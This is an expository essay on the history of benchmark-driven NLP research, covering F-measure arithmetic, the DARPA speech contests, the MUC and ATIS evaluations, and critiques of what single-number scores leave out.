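# Benchmark-Driven Progress in Natural Language Processing and What Sortable Metrics Leave Out

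## What are shared tasks, metrics and leaderboards?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, transcription, answering questions and extracting names and dates from text. Since the late 1980s, researchers have compared their NLP systems mainly on benchmarks. A benchmark combines a task, a fixed dataset and a metric, which is a rule for turning a system's outputs into a number. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers must have adopted the combination as a shared way of comparing systems.

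Before language researchers adopted shared tests, computer buyers in the 1960s ran the same sample programs on several machines to decide which one to purchase. The idea reached speech and language research in the mid-1980s, when Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US defence research agency, restarted funding for the field by insisting on evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall what the field was like before. When Kenneth Church was about to write a 1988 paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), colleagues told him, wrongly, that the field had already solved that problem, along with the rest of syntax. The common task method, which grew out of Wayne's programme, combines shared data, withheld test sets and automatic scoring. The MUC and ATIS evaluations applied it to written reports and to spoken questions about air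 travel. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, and today's chat leaderboards descend from it.

### The parts of a benchmark

The word "task" can mean a description of what a system should do or a list of examples. In speech recognition, the description is that the system takes a recording and produces a transcript. The list is whatever recordings and transcripts the dataset contains. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) takes this distinction from the computational linguist David Schlangen. The distinction matters because people discuss results in terms of the description, while a system's score depends only on the list.

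Researchers split the list into a training set, from which a system learns, and a test set, on which they score it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Without the split, a program that had only memorised its training answers would get a perfect score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions under which a test score fairly estimates how a system would do on new examples: the test data played no part in building the system, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate covers only new examples from that same source, and what a customer types next year may come from a rather different one.

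A leaderboard is a public list of systems sorted by their score on a benchmark, and the best score so far is the state of the art.

A shared task is an organised evaluation in which several groups run their systems on the same unseen test data and the organisers score them all in the same way. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, counted 67 of them at three major NLP conferences in 2020. Some research areas call these events challenges, evaluation campaigns or benchmarks. It is useful to separate the last term, because a shared task has a deadline but the benchmark it leaves behind can stay in use for years.

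### From training to a place in the ranking

One example is NL4Opt, a competition on turning written descriptions of optimisation problems into mathematical form. Each team receives a training set and a development set, which contains more examples with answers for checking progress. The team trains and adjusts a model, then puts it in a folder with a script that installs the necessary software and runs the model. According to NL4Opt's *How to Submit*, the organisers then copy the test file into that folder. The script runs the model on the test data and writes a results file containing a single line with the score, for example 0.60. The organisers use that line to update the leaderboard.

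Organisers usually limit the number of submissions, because a team with unlimited tries can learn about the hidden answers from the scores alone. NL4Opt allowed three submissions for each part of the competition. A 2017 shared task on judging the strength of emotion in tweets allowed one. Its organisers released the correct answers soon after the evaluation period. Their *Directions for participating in the WASSA-2017 Emotion Intensity Shared task via CodaLab* encouraged teams to report results from other variants of their systems in their papers. CodaLab, the website that hosted the competition, showed only one score per user, so readers had to look in the papers for any other results.

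### Accuracy, precision, recall and F-measure

The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of test items that a system gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{all test items}}$$

Accuracy works well when every item needs an answer, as in part-of-speech tagging, but badly when most items need none. A slide from Mississippi State University on finding names in text gives the example "Mr. Sears bought a new suit at Sears in Washington yesterday." The answer key labels four of the eleven words, marking the first "Sears" as a person, the second as an organisation, "Washington" as a location and "yesterday" as a time. A program that labels nothing still gets the other seven words right, so its accuracy is 7/11, or 64%.

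Precision and recall avoid this by counting only labels. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system found.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels the system gave}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels in the key}}$$

Suppose system A labels both instances of "Sears" as organisations, labels Washington as a location and misses "yesterday". Two of its three labels are correct, and the key contains four labels, so its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4.

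The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For system A this comes to 4/7, or 0.57. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of a textbook on document retrieval, gives the formula a simple interpretation based on two sets, the right answers and the answers the system gave. The mismatch between them is the number of answers that appear in only one set, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, and F is one minus that mismatch. This is the same as twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the sizes. In the example, two of the three labels given are correct and the key has four, so F is (2 × 2)/(4 + 3), again 4/7.

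Suppose a system B labels ten of the eleven words, including all four that should be labeled. Its F-measure is also exactly 4/7, though no one would want to read its output.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given | 3 | 10 |
| Correct labels, out of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plain average of precision and recall | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| F-measure | 0.57 | 0.57 |
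| F-measure favouring recall (β = 2) | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| F-measure favouring precision (β = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The last two rows use the general form of the measure, in which a weight β sets how many times more recall matters than precision:

$$F_{\beta} = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

System B wins easily with β at 2 and loses with β at 0.5, even though the outputs are the same. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a missed name is worse than a false one, and setting β to 1, as is usual, is also a decision. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) argues that the measure is unsuitable for most of the contexts in which people use it, while conceding that it is among the most common single-number measures in the field.

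### Why a ranking needs one number per system

Sorting systems from best to worst requires deciding which system in every pair is better, and doing so consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Scoring each system on two metrics does not guarantee this. A system that leads on both precision and recall is clearly better, but van Rijsbergen held that when A leads on precision and B on recall, there is "no absolute sense" in which one pair of values is better than the other. People have to choose how to rank such systems.

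Church and Hestness explain that most systems can trade precision against recall by being more or less cautious, so each system has a curve rather than a single score. Researchers proposing a new method want its curve to lie above the old one everywhere. The curves can cross, although Church and Hestness say that this seldom happens in practice, and it is often convenient to reduce precision and recall to "a single figure of merit". A field that has such a figure can easily make a leaderboard. The choice of figure depends partly on custom. People who work on document retrieval prefer F, while those who identify speakers by voice prefer the equal error rate, which is the error at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Church and Hestness also complain that leaderboards rarely print error bars, so readers can't tell whether a system's lead is due to chance.

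People wanted to compare systems by a single number before leaderboards existed. In 1967 the psychologist John Swets, quoted by van Rijsbergen, asked for a measure of retrieval that would be a single number, easy to pass on and immediately understood, and that would allow a "complete ordering of different performances". Buyers of computer hardware wanted the same thing in the late 1980s, when vendors each published different figures for different programs. John Mashey, a founder of the hardware benchmark SPEC, told Hestness that too many numbers could overwhelm a buyer. SPEC therefore gave each machine one average and made the separate results available to anyone who wanted more detail. But Mashey also warned that "even the right mean with no distribution can be misleading", as Ruder (2021) quotes in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*.

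Leaderboards for chat models often use people's preferences between two replies instead of an answer key. They still give each model a single score, usually computed with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each contestant's strength from head-to-head results. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) study this procedure.

### Qualitative performance, construct validity and practical utility

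Suppose a hotel chain uses software to sort guest reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. For a review labeled "very positive" in the answer key, one system answers "positive" and another answers "very negative". Under accuracy, these count as equal errors. The first would hardly matter to the hotel, but the second might lead it to send an apology to a delighted guest. Ruder uses this kind of confusion to show that some errors do more harm than others even when the metric counts them equally.

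That difference is part of qualitative performance, which is what a person could describe about a system's behaviour that its score does not record, such as which errors it makes, how serious they are and how it treats the user. The term is easy to confuse with two others.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It is a property of the test and the conclusions people draw from it, not of any single system. If the word "great" were enough to classify every review in the hotel's test set, a high score would show that a system could spot "great" but would be little evidence that it understood opinions. A poor metric can also weaken construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that allows five guesses per picture. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature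 schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan earn full marks. A system that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign earns nothing, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

Practical utility is the benefit a particular user gets from a system in real use, minus the time, effort and money it takes. Even if a test measured the understanding of opinions perfectly, the winning system could be useless to the hotel because it is too slow or costs more to run than the complaints it catches are worth. Van Rijsbergen wrote that whether a system is worth having "depends on the individual user". In the same chapter, he reports that in 1966 Cyril Cleverdon, a pioneer of retrieval testing, listed six measurable things about a retrieval system: how much relevant material its collection covers, how long an answer takes, how the system presents it, how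 much effort the user must make, recall, and precision. Researchers later defined "effectiveness" by recall and precision alone, on the assumption, which van Rijsbergen states openly, that a more effective system will satisfy its users more.

### Three claims about benchmarks

Criticism of benchmark-driven research contains three separate claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

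Benchmarks steer research by influencing which problems people work on and which methods survive. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that researchers now justify a new machine learning algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art. In 1996, *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)*, a paper on software for language research, suggested that the American practice of tying funding to metrics had made researchers willing to pursue any method that scored well, whatever its theoretical purity. It also mentioned a tendency to exclude novelty when every site works on the same tasks. Steering may still be good if it favors worthwhile problems and methods.

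Another claim is that scores discard information. This is certainly true, since systems A and B above have the same F-measure and nobody could reconstruct either system's output from it. People can reasonably disagree about how much of the lost information anyone needed.

The last claim is that optimising scores can take priority over usefulness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) come close to this in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, where they write that the focus on performance has been "at the expense of" compactness, fairness and energy efficiency. They also credit benchmarks such as GLUE with helping to drive advances. Parra Escartín and colleagues warn that teams who tune only to automatic metrics may lose sight of real applications.

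The claim that the score overrides usefulness is much stronger than the claim that it loses information, because a crude metric can still be a good guide. Ruder reports an argument by the linguist Mark Liberman that research lasting decades needs only cheap measures that point roughly towards the distant goal. Word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition, has been such a guide even though it treats every word as equally important. For the score to override usefulness, the discarded information has to matter to users, and developers have to optimise the score so hard that it stops tracking usefulness. The evidence would have to be a system whose score rose through tuning that left its users no better off, or worse off.

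Tuning a system to an imperfect metric does not always make the system worse, even where one would expect it to. BLEU is an automatic metric that scores a machine translation by its overlap with human translations, and it leaves out a great deal. In 2003 the translation researcher Franz Och proposed automatically adjusting a translation system to raise its score on such a metric. Church and Hestness remember finding the idea disturbing, since a search through enough candidate translations should turn up bad ones that happen to score well, but they judged that it "worked remarkably well".

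## How did the MUC and ATIS evaluations come to direct research?

John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, did much to reduce American funding for language technology. In 1966 he chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", though it still recommended funding computational linguistics (Hirst, 2013). Three years later, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce accused people in speech recognition of selling glamour to careless funders, and compared the field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". According to Koch and Peterson's history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), his criticism largely ended interest in funding the field until 1986, apart from one more push on speech recognition between 1972 and 1975.

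Funders had no good way to tell whether Pierce was right about a given project. Koch and Peterson quote a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's large computing programme of the 1980s. DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they paid for, and the researchers kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of them. Managers therefore judged a presentation by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

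In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Each group would build a speech recogniser and run it on recordings it had never heard, and the group whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All the groups had to share their methods. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but people took part because money was scarce. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Charles Wayne, Church (2017) thinks that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time, because an emphasis on evaluation protected such research from Pierce's charge of glamour and deceit.

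### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) brought a system built on rules written by experts. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, brought a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities. The program estimates those probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to write down what a vowel sounds like before an "n". To everyone's surprise, the statistical system came out slightly ahead. Wayne invited five more teams the next year, and Koch and Peterson report that the statistical system won decisively.

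These contests scored programs by the share of words they got right. People at the time knew this measure was crude, because it ignored how common a word was, what it meant, whether it belonged to an idiom and how much the rest of the sentence depended on it. Yet it settled a dispute that years of argument had not, since no one could credibly deny that a speech recogniser should get more words right. Koch and Peterson attribute the earlier deadlock to the older camps in AI never having agreed on what made a theory good. Some wanted a program to work as the mind does, others wanted it to resemble the brain, and others cared most about formal logic. Linguists who favoured theory had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, one of the BBN scientists who built them.

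A crude measure is also good enough to pick the winner when the gap is wide. Word accuracy could have picked the wrong winner in 1988 only if the rule-based system had made many more mistakes than its rival and those mistakes had fallen on words that hardly mattered. After the narrow result of 1987, a sceptic could have believed something like that, and the organisers themselves could have dismissed that result as a fluke, but the second contest made both explanations much harder to believe.

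The contests did not settle which of two theories of language was right. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s. Makhoul attributes their poor reputation to computers that were too slow, and digital recordings that were too few, to train a model with so many adjustable quantities. The same contest ten years earlier might well have gone the other way. The linguist Mark Liberman and Wayne himself later credited DARPA's approach with the breakthroughs that followed. The summary of their article by AAAI, the American association for AI research, lists the common task method alongside strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and rapidly growing computing power. Because the decade cannot be rerun without the contests, it is difficult to say how much each factor contributed to the progress.

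By 1991 Wayne was describing two programmes, in speech and in natural language, meant to supply technology that the Department of Defense needed. He wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that both "emphasize objective performance evaluation". Written language was harder to evaluate this way than transcription, because a transcript can be marked right or wrong word by word, while there was no agreed way to mark a program's understanding of a paragraph.

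### MUC and the template

The Message Understanding Conferences, or MUCs, began in 1987 at a US Navy research centre in San Diego that wanted software to analyse military messages. Unusually, only groups that submitted a system to the evaluation could attend, as Grishman and Sundheim describe in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*. The organisers sent out sample messages and instructions on what information to extract. The groups built their systems, and shortly before the meeting they received test messages, which they had to process without changing their systems. The organisers then compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand.

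At the first MUC, each group chose its own way of recording what was in a message, and there was no formal scoring. By the second, in 1989, the task had become template filling. A template is a form with slots for facts about one kind of event, such as who did it, to whom, where and when. The organisers had in effect defined understanding a message as filling in a template correctly, which had the great advantage that a computer could mark the completed templates.

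The messages for MUC-3, in 1991, were reports of terrorism in Central and South America. One, from Bogotá, was about the kidnapping of Federico Estrada Vélez, a Liberal senator, on 3 April 1990. He had left his house in Medellín without bodyguards. While he waited at a traffic light, three heavily armed men forced him out of his car and into a blue Renault. Hours later a group called the Extraditables telephoned the police and the media to claim responsibility and say they would release him with a message for the government.

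The template had 18 slots. Several, such as those for damage to buildings, did not apply to a kidnapping. Ten slots had an answer, not counting the identification numbers. The table shows the answer key beside the output of an invented system.

| Slot | Answer key | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 April 1990 | 3 April 1990 |
| Type of incident | Kidnapping | Kidnapping |
| Category | Terrorist act | Terrorist act |
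| Perpetrators (individuals) | "Three heavily armed men" | "Three heavily armed men" |
| Perpetrators (organisation) | "The Extraditables" | (blank) |
| Confidence in the organisation's role | Claimed or admitted | (blank) |
| Human target | Federico Estrada Vélez | Federico Estrada Vélez |
| Number of human targets | 1 | 3 |
| Type of human target | Government official | Government official |
| Location | Medellín, Colombia | Bogotá, Colombia |

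The system filled eight slots and got six right, so its precision is 6/8, or 75%, its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its F-measure is 67%. The system took the location from the dateline and confused the number of kidnappers with the number of victims, and both mistakes lower the score by the same amount. The report also mentions that a week earlier the senator had rejected talks between the government and the drug traffickers. An analyst might consider that the most important sentence in the message, but the template has no slot for it, so a system that ignored it would get the same score.

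### From 10 slots to 47

The template had 10 slots in 1989, 18 in MUC-3, and 24 in MUC-4 in 1992. MUC-5, in 1993, offered two subjects, international joint ventures and the manufacture of electronic circuits, in both English and Japanese. The joint-venture task alone had 47 slots, which the organisers divided among 11 kinds of linked record, and the instructions ran to more than 40 pages.

One MUC-5 article reported that Bridgestone Sports was setting up a company in Taiwan to make golf clubs. A system had to create linked records for each of the partners and the new company, and give the product a two-digit code from the US government's classification of industries, which for golf clubs was 39. It also had to record the ownership shares. The article gave Bridgestone 75%, a Taiwanese casting firm 15%, and a trading house called Taga "the remainder", so the system had to work out Taga's 10%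 by subtraction. Grishman and Sundheim thought each such feature made the extracted information more valuable, but together they required a lot of programming that had little to do with language.

The best system at MUC-5 had a recall of 57% and a precision of 64%, which gives

$$F = \frac{2 \times 57 \times 64}{57 + 64} \approx 60$$

On the four kinds of record that the organisers considered central, the system had 73% recall and 74% precision, for an F-measure between 73 and 74. The score of 60 alone does not show that the system did much better on the core of the task than on its details.

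Grishman and Sundheim found some of this performance impressive, but they were also uneasy about it. Most groups had spent six months adapting their systems to the MUC-5 tasks, and a few had spent considerably longer. They questioned how many real customers could justify paying one or more developers for half a year to extract one kind of fact. Much of the work would be useless for any other subject, and it was unclear whether the underlying technology was improving. They also worried that systems were moving towards "relatively shallow understanding techniques", mainly matching patterns of neighbouring words, and that too few people were working on anything deeper.

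These are the organisers' impressions, unsupported by a count of the groups that gave up deeper methods or a record of their reasons. Still, Grishman and Sundheim had good reason to present the MUCs favourably, and in the same paper they write that the conferences "substantially shaped the research program in information extraction". If the conferences are credited with the field's progress, they are probably also partly responsible for its habits.

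### What happened to the deeper tests

In December 1993 DARPA brought together researchers and officials to plan MUC-6. They wanted components that people could use immediately, systems that developers could quickly adapt to a new subject, and more work on deep understanding. DARPA strongly encouraged the planning committee to pursue the third goal, and the committee proposed three new tests of a system's internal processing.

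The first was coreference, in which a system would have to mark which phrases refer to the same thing, such as "Mr. James", "he" and "his". The second was word sense disambiguation, in which it would pick the meaning of every noun, verb, adjective and adverb from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by sense. The third was predicate-argument structure, in which it would produce a tree showing how the parts of a sentence relate, including who did what to whom. The committee admitted that these tests assumed a particular view of how a program should analyse text, and that they might turn out to be "irrelevant distractions" if the technology developed differently.

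In the spring of 1994, volunteers, most of them veterans of earlier MUCs, tried marking up one short newspaper article by hand for each test. WordNet's distinctions were sometimes too fine for the volunteers to apply consistently. When marking sentence structure, the group had to settle a new question for almost every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases. Even coreference caused trouble, because people could not reliably distinguish a part of something from a member of a set. The organisers eventually limited that test to cases where two phrases refer to exactly the same thing.

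At a meeting in June 1994, the committee decided that the plan was too ambitious and kept only the coreference test, whose problems looked the easiest to fix. The members also believed that coreference was critical to information extraction, whereas most extraction systems did not build full sentence structures and made little use of word senses. This second reason is strange. The committee had wanted the new tests because extraction systems were shallow, but it dropped two of them partly because shallow systems did not need what those tests measured. There was still a real practical obstacle, because a test with an automatic score needs an answer key, and the trial had shown how much the annotators would have to settle before they could write one.

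MUC-6 took place in the autumn of 1995 with 16 participating groups. Seven entered the coreference test. Fifteen entered the much simpler named entity test, in which systems marked names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, times, sums of money and percentages. Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* reports that half of the 20 named entity systems scored above 90 on the F-measure and the best reached 96.42. Scoring one human annotator's draft against another's gave 96.68.

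Sundheim concluded that identifying common kinds of name was largely a solved problem, but she was careful about what the figures covered. The test used only 30 articles, all from the *Wall Street Journal* and weighted towards business news. When the makers of the winning system ran it on the same text in all capitals, the format of the military messages and terrorism reports in earlier MUCs, its F-measure fell by almost ten points. Several systems also marked "60 pounds" as money in a phrase about a Mr. Dooner "who recently lost 60 pounds".

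The organisers had more success with portability. They replaced the enormous MUC-5 template with a small one about changes in company management, and gave groups only four weeks between the announcement of the subject and the arrival of the test articles. Most systems reached 40% to 50% recall and 60% to 70% precision. Grishman and Sundheim note that comparisons between different subjects are difficult, but they judged these scores comparable to the best from earlier MUCs, even though groups had spent weeks rather than months on the work. So the test could direct research towards something useful when its designers saw a problem and changed the rules. They managed this for speed of adaptation, which they could measure in weeks, but they had no similarly simple measure for depth of understanding.

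### ATIS and the right answer

Over the same years, DARPA's speech researchers worked on the Air Travel Information System, or ATIS, which they first used as a common test in 1990. Volunteers received a problem, such as planning a four-city business trip for a client who liked flying on different kinds of aircraft, and asked a computer for flights and fares in their own words. The systems had to cope with spontaneous speech, including false starts.

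In *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, a paper from the start of the project, Price makes the case for scoring such systems automatically. She writes that asking whether users seem to like a system is encouraging and "can even sell systems", but people who cannot watch the system need numbers. Automatic scoring avoids human fatigue and bias, whether deliberate or not. It can also cover far more data, which matters because people differ so much in how they speak. Price also warns that "Numbers alone are insufficient" and that the needs of a common evaluation sometimes conflict with those of a well-designed system.

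The ATIS teams had no agreed way to write down what a question meant, and each system represented meaning differently, so they compared answers. If a system retrieved the right rows from the shared database of flights, the scorers assumed it had understood the question. Boisen and Bates acknowledge in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* that a system could get the right answer for the wrong reason, especially when few answers were possible, as with yes-or-no questions. They considered the method adequate for the time because anything more precise would have cost much more.

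Even this required a surprising amount of agreement. Boisen and Bates give the example "List the direct flights from Boston to Dallas that serve meals." The groups had to decide whether a flight counts as direct if it stops in Chicago but passengers stay on board, and whether a snack is a meal. They set out rules for such matters in a document called the Principles of Interpretation, which eventually grew to about ten pages. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, thought it remarkable that so short a document was enough for some 10,000 utterances. They took it as evidence that people can write down rules for interpreting language, at least for air travel, well enough for a computer to score the results.

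Annotators put each utterance into one of three classes. Class A utterances, such as "Show me flights from Denver to Dallas", make sense alone. Class D utterances, such as "Which of them leave before noon?", depend on something earlier. Class X holds everything the annotators could not match with a reference answer from the database, including questions that were too vague or outside its scope. The organisers scored only class A at first, and over two years they extended the scoring to class D. In the November 1992 test, 427 of the 1,002 utterances were in class A, 247 in class D and 328 in class X, so nearly a third had no effect on the score.

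Another rule came from a suspicion that groups were exploiting the scoring. Originally, an answer was correct if it contained the required information, and extra information carried no penalty. A system could therefore reply with an entire database row, giving the airline, flight number, departure and arrival times, both cities and the snack. Boisen and Bates point out that the same row would have passed as an answer to "When does American Airlines flight 152 leave?" and to a question about whether the 9:20 to Chicago served meals. In *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues report that people at a February 1991 meeting voiced concern that some sites might be deliberately "over-generating" in this way.

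For the 1992 tests the organisers therefore gave each question a minimum and a maximum answer. A correct reply had to contain everything in the minimum and nothing beyond the maximum. For a question about a flight's arrival time, the minimum was the flight's identifier and the time. The maximum added the airline and the flight number, but a system that included the fare or the meal service got no credit. Boisen and Bates judged that this reduced the temptation to pad answers. The rule also made the score better reflect what a traveller would want, since few people who ask when a plane lands also want to know about the meal service.

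### The price of a wrong answer

A system that did not understand a question could say so. The organisers assumed that this was less harmful than giving false information, and from 1991 they used a weighted error that counted a wrong answer twice:

$$\text{weighted error} = \text{percentage with no answer} + 2 \times \text{percentage wrong}$$

In December 1993 they dropped the weighting and reported the percentage of questions that a system failed to answer correctly. This choice can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical comparison, System A answers 10% of questions wrongly and declines another 10%, while System B never answers wrongly but declines 25%.

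| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong | 10% | 0% |
| No answer | 10% | 25% |
| Weighted error (wrong answers count 2) | 30 | 25 |
| Error with wrong answers counting 1.25 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Unweighted error | 20 | 25 |

B scores better under the old rule, and A scores better under the new one. They tie when a wrong answer counts one and a half times as much as no answer.

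The old and new rules also give developers different reasons to let a system guess. Suppose a system is 40% sure of its answer. Under the old rule, its expected penalty for answering is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, and the penalty for declining is 1, so it should decline. In general, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Under the new rule, the expected penalty for answering is 0.6, and the penalty for declining is still 1. A developer who wants the best unweighted score should therefore make the system answer every question, however little it has understood.

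Hirschman and colleagues mention some evidence of how much wrong answers hurt users. In an experiment with one system, people noticed an error before asking their next question 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, they lost several turns. The experimenters estimated that a wrong answer from that system was only about 1.25 times as bad as no answer, which would put A ahead. But this was a single system, and someone who fails to notice that a flight leaves on Wednesday may lose more than a few turns. *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task*, by Dahl, Bates and colleagues, lists the 1993 removal of the penalty among revisions that aimed at a more accurate metric and a closer match to a real task, but it does not explain how dropping the penalty served either aim.

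The scores were less exact than a ranking suggests. In February 1992, the weighted error on typed versions of the questions ranged from 30.1% to 75.4%, with five systems between 30.1% and 33.9%. Boisen and Bates had estimated that on the 1991 test, which had 145 questions, a difference of less than about eight points could easily be chance. For the 687 scored questions of 1992, their formula gives a threshold of about three and a half points, nearly the whole gap between the best and worst of those five systems. Averages also hid large differences between speakers. In 1991, BBN's system answered 75% of one person's questions correctly and 10% of another's.

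The participants took the scores seriously. After the preliminary results of February 1992, they filed 122 requests for corrections, and Pallett and colleagues report that the organisers changed the reference material for 125 utterances, about 13% of the test. Most of the problems were faulty software, transcripts or annotations, but 20 involved disagreements about how to interpret a question.

### What the score discouraged

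Hirschman and colleagues wrote in 1993 that evaluation procedures "force research choices in a world of limited resources", and they listed cases where ATIS forced poor ones. A good travel agent answers an incomplete request with a question, such as which day the customer wants to fly. An ATIS system got no credit for doing this, because only a database answer could be correct. If the user's reply made sense only as a response to the system's question, annotators put it in class X, which was not scored. The organisers wrote that the method "actively discourages experimentation with mixed initiative", meaning conversation in which either side can take the lead, which they expected many real applications to need.

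Speed did not count either, though it greatly affects what a system is like to use. An answer could also be scored as correct when the user had good reason to reject it. If a system misheard "Tuesday" as "Wednesday" and showed Wednesday's flights, the user would think it had got the question wrong, but the answer would still match the key if all the flights ran daily. Some groups had begun to keep separate versions of their systems for demonstrations, partly because demonstrating or using a system required quite different things from producing reference answers. This is better evidence that evaluation steered research than the general worries about MUC, because it identifies a rule, the behaviour the rule penalised, and developers who were building one version for the test and another for an audience.

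In late 1992 the organisers tried a remedy, an "end-to-end" trial in which real users worked with five live systems, four spoken and one typed. Each site had eight people work through four travel problems. The systems logged every exchange with its time, and human evaluators reviewed the logs using a program from MIT. They could mark an answer as partially correct, which the automatic scoring never allowed. They also judged whether a system's questions and error messages were appropriate and whether the user had reached a valid solution. The trial also measured how long users took and, by questionnaire, how satisfied they were.

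Any two evaluators agreed about 90% of the time, and reviewing one travel problem took 5 to 15 minutes. Somewhat to the organisers' surprise, developers found the logs useful for finding faults in their systems' dialogue. *Annotation of ATIS Data*, by Hunicke-Smith and Bernstein, also reports that the method identified problems with dialogue and user interfaces that the usual scoring had not. Their group at the research institute SRI supplied some of the evaluators.

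The trial failed as a way of ranking systems. There were too few users, each site recruited its own, and some users did not follow the instructions or never found the answer, so even the time to finish a task was hard to calculate. Hirschman and colleagues had also hoped to check whether the logfile scores agreed with the ordinary ones, but several sites' live systems had become too different from their test systems to produce both kinds of answer at once. Dahl and colleagues later wrote that reliable results would probably require the same people to try every system, and that they had not continued to develop the approach. The comparison with reference answers remained the standard test. It was repeatable and produced a number for each system, whereas the logs were mostly useful for finding things to fix.

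### ATIS as a slot-filling test

Researchers were still using the ATIS data more than 25 years later, for a smaller task called slot filling. A program reads a written sentence and labels the words that supply particular facts. Given "American airlines leaving Phoenix", it should mark the first two words as an airline and the last as the city of departure. The usual version has 4,978 training sentences and 893 test sentences, all from class A. The task doesn't involve recognizing speech, holding a conversation, or answering a traveller's question.

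Scores on this version rose steadily. *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems* (Niu and Penn, 2019) lists neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of adjustable connections, with reported F-measures from 93.98 in 2013 to 97.86 in 2018. Niu and Penn could not reproduce the top result. They also found that 2.29% of the labelled slots in the test set were wrong, at a time when leading systems commonly reported error rates of between 1.2% and 6%. Some mistakes were simple, such as "New York" marked as a city where the speaker meant the state. Several test questions were impossible to answer because they asked "What is" followed by a placeholder, where someone preparing the data had removed the rare word that the question was about.

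Niu and Penn corrected the key, retrained five neural models and compared them with a grammar they had written by hand, with 330 rules for building phrases. They also ran a version of the test in which they replaced each name with another of the same kind that had never appeared in that role. For example, Toronto appears in ATIS as the start or end of a journey but never as a stopover, so they made it one.

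| F-measure | Original test | Corrected test | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neural models (lowest to highest) | 93.56 to 95.02 | 95.77 to 97.61 | 84.31 to 93.60 |
| Hand-written grammar | 93.00 | 95.82 | 92.92 |

The grammar's 95.82 therefore can't be compared directly with the 97.86 in the literature, which comes from the uncorrected test. On the corrected test, the grammar scored slightly higher than the weakest neural model and less than two points below the strongest. With the names swapped, that strongest model came last, at 84.31. Niu and Penn conclude that the neural models had overfitted, relying too much on which names usually fill which slots and too little on the surrounding sentence. The evidence is strong for the model that came last, but weaker than their general conclusion suggests for the other four, which stayed within about a point of the grammar.

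They agree with earlier critics that ATIS is "shallow", meaning it has little training data and little variety in its words and sentence structures. They think there may be very little left to gain from slot filling on it. However, their own grammar could completely analyze only about 80% of the sentences, and its F-measure on those was 98.62. They suggest using ATIS to develop better and more portable parsers, programs that work out the structure of a sentence. The planners of MUC-6 had proposed testing much the same ability, predicate-argument structure, but dropped the test in 1994 when they cut back a plan that had become too ambitious.

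## How did GLUE turn language understanding into one score, and what did the score show?

When Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced *GLUE*, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, most language-understanding programs handled a single task, although people can use a language for almost anything. *GLUE* therefore collected nine English tasks and gave each system one overall score. It reused datasets that already had answers, which avoided the need to write answer keys, a serious obstacle to the deeper tests planned for MUC-6.

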